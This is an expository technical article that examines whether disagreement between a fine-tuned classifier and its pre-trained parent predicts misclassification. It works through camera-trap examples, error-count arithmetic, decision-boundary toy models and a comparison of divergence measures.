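# Using disagreement between a fine-tuned model and its pre-trained parent to predict misclassification

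## What the two models share and why their disagreement might mark errors

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large dataset and training it further on a smaller one from the setting where it will be used. The original network is the parent model, and the result is the fine-tuned model. Anyone who still has both can run them on the same input and compare the outputs. Researchers in software testing have proposed using this comparison to predict which of a fine-tuned classifier's answers are wrong before anyone knows the correct ones.

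A conservation group might monitor mammals with camera traps, which photograph whatever sets off their motion sensors. The group installs a camera at a new site, labels some of the early pictures and fine-tunes its species classifier on them. Over the next few months the camera takes 8,000 more pictures, of which volunteers have time to label 300 (the labelling budget). If the fine-tuned model is wrong on one picture in ten, it misclassifies 800 of them, and a random sample of 300 will contain about 30 of those errors. The volunteers would find many more by labelling the pictures the model is most likely to have misclassified, if they could predict well which ones those are.

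Networks can be much less accurate at new sites. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an earlier test of six networks on Canadian park images. The best network correctly classified 95.6% of images from camera locations in its training data and 68.7% of those from other locations. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so networks learn the background as well as the animal.

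### Scores, boundaries and shifts

For each picture, the classifier computes one raw score per species, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit for species $i$ and the sum runs over all the species. Logits of 2 for fox, 1 for badger and 0 for cat become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier labels the picture with the highest-scoring species, here fox. The decision boundary between fox and badger is the set of possible pictures for which the two tie for first place, and it separates pictures labelled "fox" from those labelled "badger".

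Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, which changes its scores and therefore its boundaries. Suppose the new camera sits low to the ground and the parent labels many badgers seen head-on as "fox". Training on labelled badger images from that camera moves the boundary until most of them fall on the badger side, though a few images of real foxes may end up there too.

In this example the pictures have changed but the meaning of the labels has not, so "badger" is still the correct label for a badger photographed from an odd angle. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, a 2025 paper on prediction under changing data, lists illumination, camera angle and background among the things that differ between camera traps.

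The same paper trains its classifier on one set of cameras and tests it on another, which alone is enough to cause a shift. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. This would happen if the group had always filed pictures showing only a tail at the edge of the frame as "empty" and then decided to file them by species.

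### The claim and its three assumptions

In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing the two models in a setting close to that of the conservation group: a parent trained on plenty of data, a much smaller labelled set from the new setting, a large unlabelled pool and a small labelling budget. Both models choose from the same labels, and the fine-tuned model is more accurate on the new data. Because the fine-tuned model keeps much of the parent's knowledge, the two behave alike on many inputs, and when they do, the answer is more likely to be correct. When they diverge, "regardless of how we measure this divergence", the input probably lies where fine-tuning moved the decision boundary, and an error is more likely.

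That argument contains three assumptions:

1. Likeness: the two models give similar outputs on many inputs from the new setting.
2. Agreement: where the outputs are similar, the fine-tuned model is usually right.
3. Divergence: where the outputs differ, fine-tuning has moved the boundary, and the fine-tuned model is wrong more often than it is elsewhere.

If the agreement and divergence assumptions only compare error rates with the average, they are the same claim, because errors that are more common than average when the models disagree must be less common than average when they agree. They are different claims if "usually right" means a specific accuracy, such as 97%. A group that plans to leave every picture the models agree on unread needs that level of accuracy.

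The simplest comparison is between the two models' top answers. Label disagreement means that these answers differ. If each picture has one correct label, there are five possible outcomes, shown here for a photograph of a badger.

| Outcome | Parent model | Fine-tuned model | Do the labels differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | badger | badger | no |
| Shared error | fox | fox | no |
| Repair | fox | badger | yes |
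| Regression | badger | fox | yes |
| Separate errors | fox | cat | yes |

There is some direct evidence on how alike the two models are. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that two models fine-tuned from the same weights make more similar mistakes than a fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned a network trained on everyday photographs to classify chest X-rays, and measured how closely its internal features still matched the parent's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers. In that last group, the fine-tuned model matched a network trained on X-rays from scratch slightly better (0.08) than it matched its parent. So the features a fine-tuned model keeps from its parent are mostly in the early layers, but disagreement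 is measured at the output. A new camera is a much smaller change than a move from photographs to X-rays, so the outputs should stay closer, but how close they stay needs to be measured.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate than its parent. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, started from BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text. They fine-tuned it on each camera's past pictures and tested it on later ones. Across 20 cameras, the parent averaged 75.8% accuracy and the naively fine-tuned model 53.2%. A better training recipe raised the average to 82.2%. At a camera where naive fine-tuning did that much harm, regressions would far outnumber repairs, so disagreement would be a good marker of errors. But the group wouldn't need that marker, because it should go back to using the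 parent.

The agreement assumption depends on the two models rarely making the same errors, and fine-tuning has no particular tendency to make shared errors rare. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), a study of language models, reports that when a model puts a high probability on a wrong answer before fine-tuning, the error tends to resist correction. If the error survives fine-tuning, both models give the same wrong answer.

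Half of the assumption about divergence follows from geometry. If two models label a picture differently, it falls on different sides of their boundaries, so fine-tuning must have moved the boundary past it. This does not show which model is right, because fine-tuning is meant to move the boundary. If the fine-tuned model is more accurate than its parent, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suppose, it must correct more errors than it introduces, and each correction is a disagreement on which it is right. Disagreements may still contain many errors, because a small training set fixes the new boundary only roughly, so the pictures it has just passed are likely to be hard to classify. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how errors are distributed.

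The link to decision boundaries is looser when divergence includes any graded measure of how far the two outputs differ. Both models may label a picture "fox", the parent with a probability of 0.95 and the fine-tuned model with 0.52. Only the scores show that gap, which is why Abbasishahkoo and colleagues prefer to work with logits. But scores can also change a lot without a boundary moving across the picture, for instance when extra training makes the model more confident about every picture from that camera.

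Concept shift can reverse the relationship between disagreement and error. Once the group decides to file tail-only pictures by species, the models may disagree because fine-tuning worked, with the parent answering "empty" and the fine-tuned model answering "fox", or agree on "empty" and both be wrong. The journal version of *MetaSel*, published in November 2025, describes the method as being for models fine-tuned to address covariate shift, which is safer than the earlier version's broader reference to distribution shifts in general.

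### Differential testing

Software testers looked for faults where two systems differ before the idea was applied to neural networks. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described feeding machine-generated programs to several C compilers and collecting the cases where the results differed. This was attractive because a computer can compare millions of results overnight, while a person has to judge whether any single result is correct. McKeeman called a differing result only a candidate for a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices open and two compilers can differ while both are correct. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe engineers at Google running two versions of the same software on one input, which is the nearest software parallel to comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent.

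Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied the method to neural networks. They took three networks for each of five datasets, started from inputs on which all three agreed, and altered each input step by step until one network gave a different answer. They attributed these disagreements to differences in the networks' decision boundaries. Disagreements were harder to find between similar networks. When the training sets of two small digit classifiers differed by 10,000 examples, the search took about 257 steps on average. With a difference of 100 examples it took 616, and with a single example it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

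Pei and colleagues' method cannot detect a mistake that every network makes. They thought this a minor problem in practice because most networks are built and trained independently, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. That reasoning does not apply to a fine-tuned model and its parent, which are far from independent. A disagreement also does not show which network is wrong, a limitation that *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) puts first among the weaknesses of differential testing.

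Later work compared networks with others derived from them. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) searches for images on which a compressed network disagrees with the original. It is easier to guess which of those two is wrong, because compression discards information, which makes the original the natural reference. Fine-tuning adds information but also disturbs what the parent had learned, so neither model can serve as the reference.

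Comparing a model with a derived copy may also add little to what the model provides alone. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses disagreement between a small model and a copy of itself stored at lower numerical precision to predict errors. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.684, only 0.001 higher than the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread and needs no second model. A fine-tuned model differs from its parent by more than rounding, so their disagreement could predict errors better, but it is worth computing only if it beats entropy.

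### Uses of the signal and the access it needs

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues wanted to choose which pictures to label, with budgets between 1% and 10% of the pool. A ranking is enough for this, and only the top of the ranking matters. The conservation group would label the 300 pictures that look most likely to be misclassified. It could not estimate the camera's overall accuracy from those 300, because it picked them as likely errors.

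A running system can also abstain, withholding its label and passing the case to a person. Fergus suggests a feeder that dispenses contraceptive bait to grey squirrels, opening only when a classifier recognises a grey and staying shut to the protected reds. With a second model, the feeder could stay shut whenever the two disagreed. Abstaining requires a cut-off as well as a ranking. When a correct label falls on the wrong side of the cut-off, a person reviews the case unnecessarily or, at the feeder, a grey squirrel misses its dose.

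The third use is to lower the model's stated confidence where the parent disagrees, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This is the most demanding use of the signal because the output has to be a reliable probability.

All of these uses require running both models on the same input, which roughly doubles the computation if the two are the same size. Label disagreement requires only each model's top answer, while graded measures need the logits or probabilities. The parent must also be available, as it is when its weights are openly released, but it may not be when a company sells access only to the finished model.

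The two models also need a common set of labels. This is easy with BioCLIP 2, because it scores a picture against whatever species names the user lists, and Jeon and colleagues assume that the species expected at each camera are known in advance. It is harder for the squirrel feeder, because DeepFaune, the open European classifier that Fergus fine-tuned for Britain, has a single class for squirrels. When both models correctly identified a grey squirrel, the parent would label it "squirrel" and the fine-tuned model "grey squirrel", so they would disagree even though neither was wrong. On British test pictures, the latest DeepFaune release scored 56.5% when species-level labels were required, against 90.6% for the version fine-tuned from its classifier. But when labels were merged to DeepFaune's coarser level, the parent scored 0.8 points higher than the fine-tuned version.

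Merging the labels by adding the red and grey probabilities before comparing the models removes the false disagreements. It also makes it impossible to detect a red squirrel labelled grey, which is the one error the feeder is meant to avoid. DeepFaune has no class for curlew, so the parent model cannot label one correctly.

Language models that answer in free text have no shared list of labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead uses a second model to score each token of the first model's answer in a single pass, without generating its own answer. A low probability for the first model's answer counts as disagreement.

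## When a disagreement makes an error more likely

If the conservation group knew the correct label for each of 1,000 new pictures, it could sort them into the five outcomes of the badger table: both models right, repairs, regressions, shared errors and separate errors. Whether an error is more likely when the models disagree depends only on how many pictures fall under each outcome. In practice the volunteers would have to estimate these numbers from a labelled sample, but exact counts make the arithmetic easier to follow.

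### Repairs minus regressions

Engineers already count some of these groups when they replace one version of a classifier with another. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called a regression a negative flip and a repair a positive flip in *Positive-Congruent Training*. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the share of negative flips to measure how many correct answers a system loses when it gains the option to abstain.

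*Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts predictions into four categories, one of which contains everything that both models get wrong. An error predictor has to split that category, because the models agree when they make the same error and disagree when they make different ones. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) made this split in *MUSCLE*, a study of language-model updates, for the sake of users, who may have learned to work around a familiar mistake and find a new one confusing. They counted every input on which the new model is wrong and differs from the old one. This count includes regressions, where the old model was right, and cases where the two models make different errors. Label disagreement can't find any other errors.

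Let $a$ be the number of inputs both models get right, $r$ the repairs, $g$ the regressions, $s$ the shared errors and $d$ the separate errors. The parent is right on $a + g$ inputs and the fine-tuned model on $a + r$, so the gain from fine-tuning is

$$(a + r) - (a + g) = r - g.$$

The gain in accuracy is the number of repairs minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of inputs. *FastFill* (2023) uses the same sum for image search, where performance after an update equals the starting performance plus positive flips minus negative flips. In a toy example from Yan and colleagues, an update cuts the error rate from 57% to 42%. Repairs must then exceed regressions by 15% of the inputs, however many regressions there are.

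The gain alone does not show how many repairs or regressions there were. A rise of 20 points on 1,000 pictures could come from 200 repairs and no regressions, or from 300 repairs and 100 regressions. Training does not directly influence which of these happens. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), the usual training objective lowers the chance of error over all samples without constraining the result for any particular one.

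Suppose the classifier sorts pictures only into "animal" and "empty". When both models are wrong, they must give the same label, so exactly one is right whenever they disagree. Each disagreement is therefore either a repair, where fine-tuning corrected the parent's error, or a regression, where it introduced a new one. If the fine-tuned model is more accurate than its parent, repairs outnumber regressions, so the fine-tuned model is right on most disagreements.

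With more than two labels, separate errors can make the fine-tuned model wrong on most disagreements. If fine-tuning raises accuracy only from 88% to 90%, the 1,000 pictures could consist of 870 that both models get right, 30 repairs, 10 regressions, 30 shared errors and 60 separate errors. The fine-tuned model would then be wrong on 70 of the 100 disagreements. This can only happen when the gain is small, because a large gain requires many repairs. A rise from 70% to 90% takes at least 200 repairs and leaves only 100 errors, so the fine-tuned model must be right on at least two thirds of the disagreements.

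### The condition for a useful signal

The signal can still be useful when most disagreements are correct predictions. To choose pictures for labelling, the group only needs errors to be more common where the models disagree than where they agree:

$$\frac{g + d}{r + g + d} > \frac{s}{a + s}.$$

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators puts the term $s(g + d)$ on each side. It cancels, leaving $a(g + d) > rs$. The same condition is easier to interpret when rearranged as

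$$\frac{s}{s + g + d} < \frac{a}{a + r}.$$

A disagreement makes an error more likely when the parent gives the same label for a larger share of the fine-tuned model's correct answers than of its errors. If both models are wrong but choose different labels, that counts as a disagreement.

The table shows three possible sets of 1,000 pictures. In each, the parent classifies 700 correctly and the fine-tuned model 900.

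| | 30 shared errors | 70 shared errors | 90 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 680 | 693 |
| Repairs | 220 | 220 | 207 |
| Regressions | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Shared errors | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Separate errors | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Total disagreements | 290 | 250 | 217 |
| Error rate where the models disagree | 24.1% | 12.0% | 4.6% |
| Error rate where they agree | 4.2% | 9.3% | 11.5% |

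If the models share 30 errors, the volunteers could find the other 70 of the 100 errors by labeling all 290 disagreements. A random sample of 290 pictures would contain about 29 errors. Even in this case, the fine-tuned model is right on three quarters of the disagreements. Its accuracy where the models agree is 95.8%, which is too low for a group that requires 97% before leaving those pictures unread.

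With 70 shared errors, the 250 disagreements contain 30 errors, compared with 25 in a random sample of that size. Finding five more errors hardly justifies running a second model. With 90 shared errors, disagreement makes an error less likely. The 217 disagreements contain only 10 errors, fewer than half as many as a random sample would, so the volunteers would do better to label pictures on which the models agree.

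The two accuracies alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether disagreement predicts errors. We also need to know how many of the 100 errors both models share. At these accuracies, a disagreement makes an error more likely if the models share fewer than 75 errors, and less likely if they share 78 or more. From 75 to 77, the effect depends on how the remaining errors divide into regressions and separate errors.

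If the two models' errors were unrelated, the fine-tuned model would be wrong on 10% of the 700 pictures its parent gets right, giving 70 regressions, and on 10% of the 300 its parent gets wrong, giving 30 shared errors. Yan and colleagues divide the observed number of regressions by the number expected by chance, and got about 30% for two networks trained separately on the same photographs. The table shows 20 regressions, which is 29% of the expected 70. The parent also gets the fine-tuned model's other 80 errors wrong, so how well disagreement predicts errors depends on whether the two models give the same wrong label or different ones.

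The group can narrow this down by counting disagreements, which needs no labels. Suppose it knows that fine-tuning gained $G$ correct answers, and it counts $D$ disagreements. Since $r = G + g$, the total is $D = G + 2g + d$, so the number of errors among the disagreements, $g + d$, is between $(D - G)/2$ and $D - G$. If the gain is 200 and there are 290 disagreements, between 45 and 90 of them are errors. The error rate among disagreements is then at least 15.5%, well above the overall 10%. If there are only 217 disagreements, at most 17 are errors, or 7.8%, and the group would know that disagreement makes an error less likely.

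The bounds depend heavily on the estimated gain. With 250 disagreements and a gain of exactly 200, the number of errors is between 25 and 50. If the gain could be between 150 and 250, the number of errors could be between 0 and 100, a range too wide to be useful.

### A boundary on a line

We can use a much simpler classifier to test the claim that disagreements mark errors because fine-tuning has moved the boundary. Suppose a single number $x$ describes each picture, and 1,000 pictures are spread evenly between −5 and 5, with 100 per unit. The parent classifies a picture as positive if $x$ is above 0, and the fine-tuned model if $x$ is above 2. They disagree on the 200 pictures between 0 and 2. The true threshold determines which model is right about each of these pictures.

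If the true threshold is 1, fine-tuning has moved the boundary too far, and the fine-tuned model wrongly classifies the 100 pictures between 1 and 2 as negative. The parent classified those correctly, so every error is a regression and lies among the disagreements. The parent also makes 100 errors, between 0 and 1, so fine-tuning hasn't improved accuracy. If the true threshold is 1.5, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 85% to 95%. All of the fine-tuned model's errors are still among the disagreements, and it is wrong on a quarter of them.

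If the true threshold is 3, fine-tuning has not moved the boundary far enough. Every picture between 0 and 2 is negative, so fine-tuning corrected the parent's error in all 200 disagreements. The remaining errors lie between 2 and 3, where both models wrongly classify pictures as positive. The fine-tuned model's error rate is therefore zero where the models disagree and 12.5% where they agree.

In this last version, the parent is 70% accurate and the fine-tuned model is 90% accurate, as in the table. If fine-tuning had moved the boundary to 4 instead of 2, with the true threshold still at 3, the fine-tuned model would still be 90% accurate, but all 100 of its errors would be among 400 disagreements, so 25% of the disagreements would be errors. Disagreement can therefore make an error more likely for one fine-tuned model and less likely for another with the same parent and the same accuracy,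 depending on which side of the true threshold each model's boundary falls.

Label disagreement therefore detects errors caused by moving a boundary too far and misses errors caused by not moving it far enough. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues infer that an error is likely when a boundary has moved, but this also requires assuming that fine-tuning has moved it too far, at least in places. A boundary can also move in the wrong direction, as it would here if the true threshold were −1, but the fine-tuned model would then be less accurate than its parent, and they assume it is not.

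Real images vary in many ways, so fine-tuning can move the boundary too far for some and not far enough for others. At the low camera, fine-tuning corrects most head-on badgers but misclassifies a few foxes, and it might leave badgers photographed at night on the fox side. Disagreement would then flag the newly misclassified foxes and the corrected badgers, but none of the misclassified night-time badgers.

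### What low confidence can add

The fine-tuned model's confidence can help find errors that disagreement misses. Suppose its probability of "positive" is $1/(1 + e^{-(x - 2)})$, which is 0.5 at its boundary. If the true threshold is 3, the errors lie between 2 and 3, where this probability runs from 0.5 to 0.73. They are close to the new boundary because fine-tuning moved it towards the true threshold, but not quite far enough. If the volunteers labelled the 200 pictures with the lowest confidence, those between 1 and 3, they would find all 100 errors, whereas they would find none by labelling the 200 disagreements.

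Low confidence would work equally well if the true threshold were 1, since the errors between 1 and 2 are also next to the new boundary. Disagreement could still halve the volunteers' work by splitting the uncertain pictures into two groups. The errors are the uncertain pictures on which the models disagree if the boundary has moved too far, and those on which they agree if it has not moved far enough. The volunteers would need some labelled examples to know which group to check.

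Abbasishahkoo and colleagues treat uncertainty as a second sign of error, separate from disagreement. They compare their method with others, including the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. On the line, the margin is 0.24 at $x = 2.5$ and 0.76 at $x = 4$.

Confidence helps less when the fine-tuned model's boundary is far short of the true threshold. If the true threshold were 5, the model would misclassify inputs between 2 and 5, and it would give those closest to 5 a 0.95 probability of being positive. A real network's uncertainty also follows distance from the boundary less neatly than this formula does. Yan and colleagues estimated uncertainty from a group of separately trained networks and found that regressions tended to have high uncertainty, but that the scores did not clearly separate them from other images.

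### How far small training sets move the boundary

Scaling the change made by fine-tuning can show whether it went too far. If $\theta_0$ are the parent's weights and $\theta_1$ are the fine-tuned model's, then $\theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$ gives the parent at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. On the line, let the parent's score be $x$ and the fine-tuned model's be $x - 2$. The scaled model's score is then $x - 2\alpha$, so its boundary is at $2\alpha$. The best value of $\alpha$ is 0.5 if the true threshold is 1, and 1.5 if it is 3.

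Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tried values between 0 and 1. Their main parent model was CLIP, which can classify a picture without fine-tuning by matching it to captions built from the class names. They fine-tuned the whole network on each of seven image datasets. Going halfway back towards the parent raised accuracy on all seven, including gains of 0.6 points on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs) and 2.8 points on a collection of texture images. On camera-trap pictures like those used in training, it raised a score averaged over species from 52.1 to 55.8.

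They also ran tests with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 labelled examples per class, retraining only the final layer. With one example per class, the parent was more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and mixtures close to the parent did well. With more examples, the best mixtures were closer to the fine-tuned model. When they retrained the final layer on all of ImageNet, mixing in the parent raised accuracy only from 85.2% to 85.3%.

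When only the final layer is retrained, mixing the two models' weights has the same effect as averaging their scores. If both models give "fox" their highest score, "fox" also has the highest average, so no mixture can correct a shared error. Any error that stepping back corrects must therefore be a regression or a separate error, which label disagreement would have flagged. This does not follow exactly when the whole network changes, because the mixed network's scores are not the average of the two models' scores.

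This evidence has two limitations. Wortsman and colleagues did not try values of $\alpha$ above 1, so they could not have detected cases where fine-tuning moved the boundary too little. The clearest sign that fine-tuning moved it too far came with one example per class, where the fine-tuned model was worse than its parent, so there was no reason to use it.

Other work on small training sets also suggests that the boundary can go too far:

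- *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) contains a proof that, for some shifts and small datasets, training the whole network does worse than training its first layer alone. The suggested explanation is that the network overfits the new examples and forgets useful parts of what it knew.
- *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports fine-tuning an ultrasound measurement network on sets of four images upwards. At the smallest sizes the results depended heavily on which images were drawn. The spread between draws fell from 12.87 mm to 5.72 mm as the sets grew.
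- *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) reports that on English texts, where 88.2% of the test set belonged to one class, training on 200 examples or fewer repeatedly ended in degenerate solutions. If that means giving every text the majority label, the boundary had moved past the whole minority class, and a parent that still recognised the minority would disagree on the resulting errors.

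A closely related parent seems to reduce the problem. *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2023) compared parents trained on the same classes in a different style of image with parents trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the related parents on a few examples worked better than leaving them unchanged in every configuration. With the ImageNet parents, fine-tuning the whole network did worse than training just a new final layer. The conservation group's parent was already trained on the species, so it is closer to the related parents. But a fine-tuned model can beat its parent even if its boundary hasn't moved far enough, and a closely related parent could leave more of the errors in the shared group.

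Short training can also leave a model only partly adapted to the new setting. *Get more for less* (2024) argues that a few passes over a small dataset move a model towards the best fit for a mixture of the old and new data, and that the learning rate and number of steps determine the proportions. If the volunteers trained cautiously to avoid overfitting, the boundary might not have moved far enough.

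Whether fine-tuning changes a model too much or too little can also depend on the training method, at least in language models trained on much larger sets. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and then scaled the changes, including to values of $\alpha$ above 1. The settings that improved both mathematics and general accuracy were below 1 after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and above 1 after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning often overshoots, though they judged this by the balance between the new task and general ability. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the change from the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a mathematics test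 rose up to the equivalent of about 900 steps, then fell.

None of this covers pictures unlike anything in the fine-tuning set. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) shows that in linear regression, fine-tuning learns the correct weights in the directions that the training examples cover and keeps the parent's weights in all the others. With 300 examples and 1,000 input features, fine-tuning can change the weights in at most 300 directions. *Features are fate* (2024) similarly shows that in deep linear networks, the parent's influence on the final model disappears only when there is enough data to determine the solution without the parent.

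In the linear regression case, the difference between the two models' outputs depends only on the part of an input in directions the training data covers, while the fine-tuned model's remaining error depends only on the part outside those directions. The size of the disagreement therefore may not indicate the size of the error. Image classifiers are not linear, and their training examples contain noise, so a small training set can also move the decision boundary too far in the directions it covers. If nearly all the volunteers' labelled pictures were taken in daylight, disagreement could help them find daytime animals that the model misclassifies because of fine-tuning, but it would be little help in finding night-time mistakes the model kept from its parent.

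## Choosing a measure of disagreement

If the two models give different labels to 2,000 of the conservation group's 8,000 pictures, the volunteers, who can label only 300, can't use label disagreement to choose among those 2,000. It doesn't distinguish among the other 6,000 either. Graded measures can rank pictures more finely, but two of them can put the same pictures in opposite orders.

Suppose the possible labels are fox, badger and cat. The parent gives the same logits to two pictures, A and B, and the fine-tuned model treats them differently:

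| | Logits (fox, badger, cat) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, both pictures | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | fox |
| Fine-tuned model, picture A | 6, 3, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | fox |
| Fine-tuned model, picture B | 1, 1.2, 0 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 | badger |

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the same answer as its parent on picture A, but with more confidence, and gives a different answer on picture B by a narrow margin. A volunteer with time to check only one picture would normally choose B.

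### Four ways to compare outputs

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to compare two networks, most of which average over a dataset. An error predictor needs a value for each picture, so the formulas below leave out the averaging. Let $v$ and $p$ be the parent's logits and probabilities, and $z$ and $q$ the fine-tuned model's.

Label disagreement is 1 if the top answers differ and 0 if they match:

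$$\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k v_k \neq \arg\max_k z_k\right].$$

Comparing only the two models' answers gives a measure that is easy to interpret. However, it gives picture B the same value as a picture on which the fine-tuned model is 99% sure of "badger". A tiny change in the scores can change the answer near a boundary between answers, while a large change elsewhere may not.

The per-class logit difference lists $z_k - v_k$ for each label. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues pass the whole list to a trained error predictor. To rank pictures without training anything, the group could use the list's Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_k (z_k - v_k)^2}$. This captures score changes that don't alter the predicted label, but it counts every label equally. If the scores of 98 species that never visit the site each move up or down by 1, the length is at least $\sqrt{98} \approx 9.9$, even if those species'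 probabilities stay close to zero.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the parent to the fine-tuned model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Because each term is multiplied by the parent's probability, species that the parent considers almost impossible hardly count. The value depends on which model comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both models with their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

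$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1, and compares language models layer by layer.

Relative support is the parent's probability for the fine-tuned model's answer, $\hat{y}$, divided by the parent's highest probability:

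$$\frac{p_{\hat{y}}}{\max_k p_k} = e^{\,v_{\hat{y}} - \max_k v_k}.$$

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to weight each disagreement when adjusting a language model's confidence. The measure is 1 whenever the models agree, and approaches 0 when the parent assigns the fine-tuned model's answer a much lower probability than its own.

### Opposite rankings

The measures do not agree about which picture shows the larger difference:

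| Measure | Picture A | Picture B | Larger difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 0 | 1 | B |
| Length of the logit difference | 4.47 | 1.02 | A |
| KL, parent to fine-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.16 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.08 | 0.04 | A |
| Relative support (lower means more disagreement) | 1 | 0.37 | B |

KL is high on picture A because the fine-tuned model gives the other animals almost no probability. The probability of "cat" falls from 9% to 0.2%, which contributes 0.33 nats even though neither model predicts "cat". Reversing the direction of KL lowers picture A's value to 0.25 but does not change the order.

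Small choices in the formula can also change the ranking. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities is 0.285 for A and 0.279 for B. The square root of the sum of the squared differences is 0.358 for A and 0.363 for B, which puts B first.

Surrogate churn, one of the measures in Klabunde and colleagues' survey, is a compromise between label disagreement and a graded measure. It divides each model's probabilities by that model's highest one, raises the results to a power $\alpha$, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives 0.23 for picture A and 0.49 for picture B. As $\alpha$ increases, these values approach 0 and 1, the values label disagreement gives.

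*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement between an image classifier and a second model by cross-entropy. For a fine-tuned model and its parent, this would be $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, or 0.46 for picture A and 1.16 for picture B. This is the preferred order, but it comes mainly from the fine-tuned model, not the parent. Cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ plus the entropy of the fine-tuned model's own probabilities, which is 0.21 for A and 1.00 for B. If cross-entropy predicts errors well, the group should check whether entropy alone, which needs no second model, does just as well.

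A graded measure is not always better than comparing answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* compares two ways of using a second language model. One has it answer the question and checks whether the answers match. The other measures its surprise at the first model's answer, using

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. For a one-token answer, this is simply 1 divided by the second model's probability for it.

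On multiple-choice exam questions, matching answers and surprise were almost equal at ranking errors above correct answers (0.756 and 0.749, where guessing scores 0.5). On school mathematics problems, matching answers scored 0.898 and surprise 0.623. Matching answers required the second model to solve each problem, whereas surprise only required it to read the first model's solution. Surprise can also be high because the second model would have worded the solution differently.

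These results come from pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the first's. A parent is usually less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so the parent's own answer may be less useful.

### When fine-tuning makes the model more confident

Picture A shows the effect of a general rise in confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues observed such a rise in post-trained language models on questions where the models and their pre-trained parents gave the same answer.

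If fine-tuning tripled the logits on every picture, no answer would change, but KL would still vary between pictures. It would be zero where the parent gave every label the same probability, close to zero where the parent was almost certain, and higher in between. Volunteers who ranked pictures by KL would then be ranking them by the parent's confidence rather than by any change in the answers.

Dividing the fine-tuned model's logits by a positive number, called a temperature $\tau$, can remove this effect. With $\tau = 3$, its logits on picture A become 2, 1 and 0, the same as the parent's, so KL falls to zero. On picture B they become 0.33, 0.4 and 0, and KL rises slightly to 0.21, so B now ranks first. The division keeps the logits in the same order, so the model's answers don't change.

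The group can choose the temperature without labels by finding the value that minimises the average KL over its pictures. For A and B together, that temperature is about 2.7, which gives KL values of 0.002 and 0.20.

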